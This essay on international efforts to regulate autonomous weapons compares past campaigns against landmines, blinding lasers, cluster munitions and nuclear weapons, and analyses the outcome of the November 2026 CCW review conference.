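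Verification would be harder still. Both Russia and Ukraine already use machine vision to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it, so finding a computer in a drone doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. The Insider adds that Ukrainian intelligence reported the same Nvidia module in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026, and that Nvidia says it cannot trace each module once resellers have it. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas and readable code persuaded the experts, but a manufacturer could easily fit an antenna or encrypt the code. Even if inspectors approved a drone's software, the army could install a different version the next day.

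The usual answer is to write the rule about people instead of machines. By 2020, discussions in the CCW had shifted from defining a category of weapon to asking what part humans must play in choosing and attacking targets. A duty to keep human control would apply to any weapon, including ones that do not exist yet. Sauer adds in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that such a duty is difficult to negotiate because it requires new diplomatic language. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because the evidence would be in orders, training and records of attacks, most of which armies keep secret.

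The negotiators of the laser ban faced a milder version of the same problem. Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide munitions and communicate, so the negotiators could not ban lasers altogether. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently, and negotiators adopted the American position in a closed meeting. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people similarly defines the prohibited weapons by their purpose. But changing the list of objects that software looks for is much easier than redesigning a laser.

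### What a state gives up by joining

Most of the 122 states that voted for the TPNW had little to give up by joining, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The states that would have had to give up more, the nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect, nearly all stayed away. No earlier treaty has made states renounce autonomous weapons, and the parts are cheap enough for almost any government to buy, so a state that joined a treaty might be giving up something it wants. This contrast is an inference from the membership of the treaties, but Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* supports part of it, naming the military value of autonomy, which states find hard to forgo, as one of the main obstacles to regulation.

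Ukraine is the clearest example. Its armed forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza. A drone that needs no radio link is useful against an enemy that jams signals. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival against ethics. Most supporters of the TPNW never faced that question so directly over a nuclear ban.

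The landmine treaty offers a better precedent than the TPNW. Armies had regarded antipersonnel mines as effective and indispensable, yet many governments agreed to destroy their stocks. Mines Action Canada draws the lesson that moral arguments often lead states to give up weapons with some perceived military use. But landmine campaigners also disputed the weapon's military value, and studies found that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of conflicts. It would be hard to make that case about autonomous drones while both armies in Ukraine are trying to develop them.

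Two things could make a treaty on autonomous weapons easier for states to accept. The treaty that campaigners want would allow many autonomous weapons under conditions, so a state could join and keep its air defences. An army can also more easily give up a weapon it does not yet depend on, although this advantage shrinks with every year of fighting in Ukraine.

### What Rosert and Sauer recommended

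Rosert and Sauer chose blinding lasers and landmines because people in the debate on autonomous weapons often cite both, and because the campaigns against them succeeded by different routes. States banned the lasers inside the CCW and the mines outside it.

The study looks at three parts of a campaign's strategy. The first is how campaigners present the issue. The message should be simple and concrete, arouse emotion and build on rules that states already accept. The second is how they deal with other actors, by recruiting allies, lobbying governments and shaming opponents. The third is which institution they choose, including whether to reform a forum or leave it.

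Sweden and Switzerland began the effort to ban blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the ICRC persuaded governments with expertise instead of public pressure. The United States first opposed the ban but became one of its main supporters. The landmine campaign was much more public. More than a thousand organisations joined it, and they publicised data from field hospitals, photographs of victims and lists of the governments obstructing a ban.

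The campaign against autonomous weapons dealt with other actors in much the same way as these two, and Rosert and Sauer did not object to that. They objected to its message and choice of institution. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction and helped opponents call the talks premature. The claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers came from the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, and better technology might make it obsolete. Calling for a ban implied that autonomous weapons were a category like mines. Rosert and Sauer also thought it too early to leave the CCW, because only 30 states supported a ban and no government had come forward to lead. Research on how norms spread suggests that about a third of all states must support a norm before the rest follow.

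They recommended that campaigners argue mainly from human dignity, ask for a legal requirement of human control instead of a ban, and stay in the CCW while challenging its consensus rule. The rule is a tradition that the convention does not require, so members could in theory take a vote.

Rosert and Sauer, like Docherty, studied only successes, and they acknowledge that their comparison cannot show which choices mattered most. They mention the TPNW only in passing, as an example of how campaigners can build a broad coalition.

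### How far the campaign has followed the advice

The campaign has come closest on human control. Rosert and Sauer noted that by 2019 it had begun to ask for a duty to maintain such control. It now asks for that duty and two prohibitions, one of which restates the duty by banning weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. Governments have moved in this direction too. By July 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, most CCW members and the ICRC supported some mixture of prohibitions and regulations. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a treaty to "regulate" autonomous weapons should contain.

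So the campaign has added a duty of control without dropping the call for a ban. Rosert and Sauer's own study suggests a reason to keep both. They observe that stigmatisation depends on clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and a duty of control does not single out any weapon to condemn. Without any prohibitions, the treaty would be easier to define, but the campaign might have less influence over states that refused to join.

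The argument from dignity has gained ground without replacing the older one. The proposed ban on weapons that target people puts the dignity argument into legal form, and Human Rights Watch's 2022 report listed dignity first among its concerns. But Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the CCW's November review conference, warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". A few days later, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

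Human Rights Watch gave the opposite advice on the consensus rule in 2022, telling governments to negotiate elsewhere. At the end of the 2021 review conference, Switzerland and 15 other states had complained about the rule's use and said countries should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom", a much weaker step than calling a vote. Meanwhile, part of Rosert and Sauer's case for staying has weakened. Stop Killer Robots now counts more than 120 states in favour of a treaty, which is four times the 2020 figure and well over a third of the world's governments, though no government has yet taken the lead.

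A vote in the CCW would achieve less than it might seem to, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. Russia and the United States could ignore one that passed over their objections.

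## Is it better to negotiate with the main military powers or without them?

The main reason to stay in the CCW is that the states building autonomous weapons, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, belong to it. Their armed forces would probably take rules they had helped to write more seriously than rules they had boycotted. But each of these states can also block the text. At the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, other governments had to make concessions to keep their support.

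### The November 2026 conference

In September, ahead of the conference, a senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the past half-year (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The United States now wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the laws of war already govern these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. Two diplomats said that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to seek their support.

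Governments had three timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

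Most of the detail below about the closed talks comes from the newsletter of Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours binding rules. The newsletter is a partisan source, but the Reuters and Associated Press reports agree with it on the outcome and on Russia's role.

The first dispute was about procedure. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and its objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. A clear majority still backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Delegates then spent the rest of the week weakening the proposal. The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United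 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
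| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up any guarantee of getting one. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, no earlier concession could have kept "negotiate" in the text.

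Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100. Two thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86, so the 98 states would have won a two-thirds vote even if the other 30 had voted no, provided that all 98 were members and voted yes. It is doubtful that all of them would have voted yes, because in September Automated Decision Research had found just over 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. Seventy votes would have been enough only if no more than 35 states had voted against.

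Few states openly oppose negotiations on autonomous weapons. In October, when the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. By comparison, 35 states voted against opening nuclear negotiations in 2016. But the October text called only for "an instrument" and left the work with the CCW in Geneva, so a state could support it without accepting a treaty or a new forum.

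### Progress or failure?

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He told reporters that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results", according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Chronicle.lu. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it an achievement, but conceded that it might also be seen as a disappointment, given Guterres's 2026 deadline. She urged governments to start work the following Monday.

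Campaigners considered the agreement to extend talks a failure. In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International and led ICAN when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, said the decision put the problem off for two more years.

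The president's reading has some support in the text. Until now the experts had only to draft elements of an instrument, but they have to produce the instrument itself by 2028, which is a small but real step. The new mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. It also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any rule it dislikes, at any session as well as at the end.

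Supporters of a treaty could also have refused the deal. In October Stop Killer Robots had advised governments to reject any mandate that did not name a protocol as its outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Any one of the 98 states could have blocked the weak text as easily as Russia had blocked the stronger one, but none did. Frederico Meyer, ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven states behind the one-year plan, gave a reason on the last day: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

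Because the conference did not collapse, governments may find it harder to leave the CCW. Carpenter's argument for using deadlock assumed that a forum would fail visibly enough for governments to walk out. A hesitant government can now say that the experts should have until 2028 to finish. After the conference, campaigners, other observers and former military officials called for a process outside the CCW, but they named no host government or date. Austria's September offer to work with any willing state is still the closest thing to a plan.

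### The nuclear treaty without the nuclear powers

The TPNW is the best guide to what happens when willing states go ahead without the main military powers. By September 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. Together they are about half of the world's states, but far fewer have joined than the 122 that voted for the text. Sweden voted yes in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024.

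No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and NATO has rejected it collectively. On the day states adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, down from about 15,000 in 2017. But most of the decline came from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600 in the same period. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

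It would be unfair to blame the TPNW for these trends, and the forum that includes the nuclear powers has done no better. The NPT review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and disputes prevented agreement again in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

The TPNW's members find it much easier to reach consensus because they want the same thing. Their first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 under a South African president, Xolisa Mabhongo. It adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and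 expressed alarm that nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals and that reliance on deterrence was growing. It also called on all other states to join the treaty, but governments that rely on deterrence remained free to ignore the declaration.

The members also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help the victims of nuclear use and testing, but they postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons, are parties to the treaty. Britain, the United States and Russia, which inherited responsibility for the Soviet tests, are not, so the treaty does not oblige them to contribute.

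### Stigmatisation

Supporters of the TPNW expect it to work through stigmatisation as well as through its membership. Stigmatisation means making a weapon so disreputable that even states outside a treaty face consequences for keeping it. Banks might stop lending to manufacturers, voters in allied countries might press their governments to join, and military planners might find the weapon harder to justify.

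The financial evidence is mixed. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided in 2018 to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, and referred to the international move to ban the weapons. In a report published in early 2025, ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 260 large investors in such companies, down from 287 a year earlier, but the value of the shares and bonds they held rose to more than $500 billion. If some investors sell for ethical reasons and others buy, the manufacturers need not lose money.

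The TPNW has more support among the public, but that support may be shallow. The political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog ran survey experiments in Japan and the United States, in which some respondents read arguments against the treaty before giving their opinion. Majorities in both countries favoured joining (about three quarters in Japan), but the opposing arguments reduced support. Neither government has moved towards membership. Public support for a treaty on autonomous weapons may also be shallow. Løvold reports that 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons in a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2026. That result concerns a treaty in general, so it doesn't show whether people would still want one that Russia had refused to sign.

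NATO members Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's parties in 2022. No NATO member sent observers to the third, in March 2025, after three years of war in Ukraine.

The actions of the treaty's opponents may be better evidence that they worry about stigma. In October 2020, just before the TPNW had enough ratifications to enter into force, the United States wrote to states that had joined, saying they had made "a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw. It would hardly have done this if it thought the treaty irrelevant. In November 2022, five months after the TPNW's members had condemned all nuclear threats, the leaders of the G20, including the United States and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Supporters claim some credit for this wording, but Russia's threats over Ukraine would also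 explain it.

All of this is evidence about what people say, sign or invest in, and no one has shown that the treaty has led any nuclear-armed state to give up a warhead. Nine years is a short time to judge by, but so far the TPNW gives little reason to expect a similar treaty to quickly restrain the states that build autonomous weapons.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and Russia's neighbours

The record of the landmine and cluster munition treaties is better. The United States joined neither, but in several ways it came to act like a member. It has barely used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 the Obama administration limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The treaties do not explain all of this, since Congress had already halted exports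 of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty.

The restraint also weakened under pressure. The first Trump administration dropped Obama's limits on mines in 2020. The Biden administration restored them in 2022, but then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a transfer of antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine.

Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025, the first by any state. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. It announced that it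 was suspending the treaty instead, and other members disputed its right to do so.

The withdrawals are the strongest evidence against negotiating without the main military powers. A treaty that binds a country but not the neighbour it fears is most likely to fail when war looks possible. A ban on autonomous drones would probably put members in an even harder position, because these drones resist jamming.

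Still, about 160 states remain in the landmine treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Espen Barth Eide, who had opened the 2013 Oslo conference and was foreign minister again, said that Norway regretted Finland's decision. He warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway belongs to NATO and can call on far more military help than Ukraine, but the same is true of the five states that left.

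### What the absent powers would miss

Human Rights Watch argues that a strong treaty can influence states that refuse to join it, while a weak one they accept may change little. On this view, it is better to set a high standard with willing states and let stigma and later accessions spread it. Powers that stay out at first may also join later, as China and France did when they joined the NPT in 1992, after 24 years outside it. But the NPT recognised them as nuclear-weapon states, so they didn't have to give up their weapons to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would presumably not make a similar exception.

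The argument against negotiating without the main military powers is that the rules matter most for the states that build these weapons. Many of the armies that had used or stockpiled landmines belonged to smaller states, so a landmine treaty could save many lives without the United States or Russia. But if a few powers and their suppliers make most of the advanced autonomous weapons, a treaty among other states would regulate weapons that its members mostly don't have. This objection is weaker if the technology spreads widely, as the cheap components in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggest it could. In that case, a treaty that restricted purchases as well as use would shrink the market even for manufacturers in states outside it.

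A treaty on autonomous weapons would also benefit from having opponents who are less united than the nuclear powers and their allies were. Belgium and Norway, both NATO members, want binding rules. If they joined, the treaty would include members of NATO, which the nuclear ban does not. Their forces would then have to work out how to fight alongside American units that use weapons the treaty forbids them to use.

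Governments do not always have to choose one forum. For landmines they have both kinds of rules. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are bound by the weaker CCW protocol of 1996, while most of the world accepts the full ban. For cluster munitions there is only the ban. In 2011 the United States, supported by Russia, China and others, pressed for a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of which had joined the full ban, refused because they thought the protocol would make newer ones respectable. The CCW decides by consensus, so their refusal defeated the protocol and left the large producers with no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions. States that begin separate talks on autonomous weapons now could face the same decision in 2028 if the CCW's experts produce an instrument that Russia and the United States would accept.
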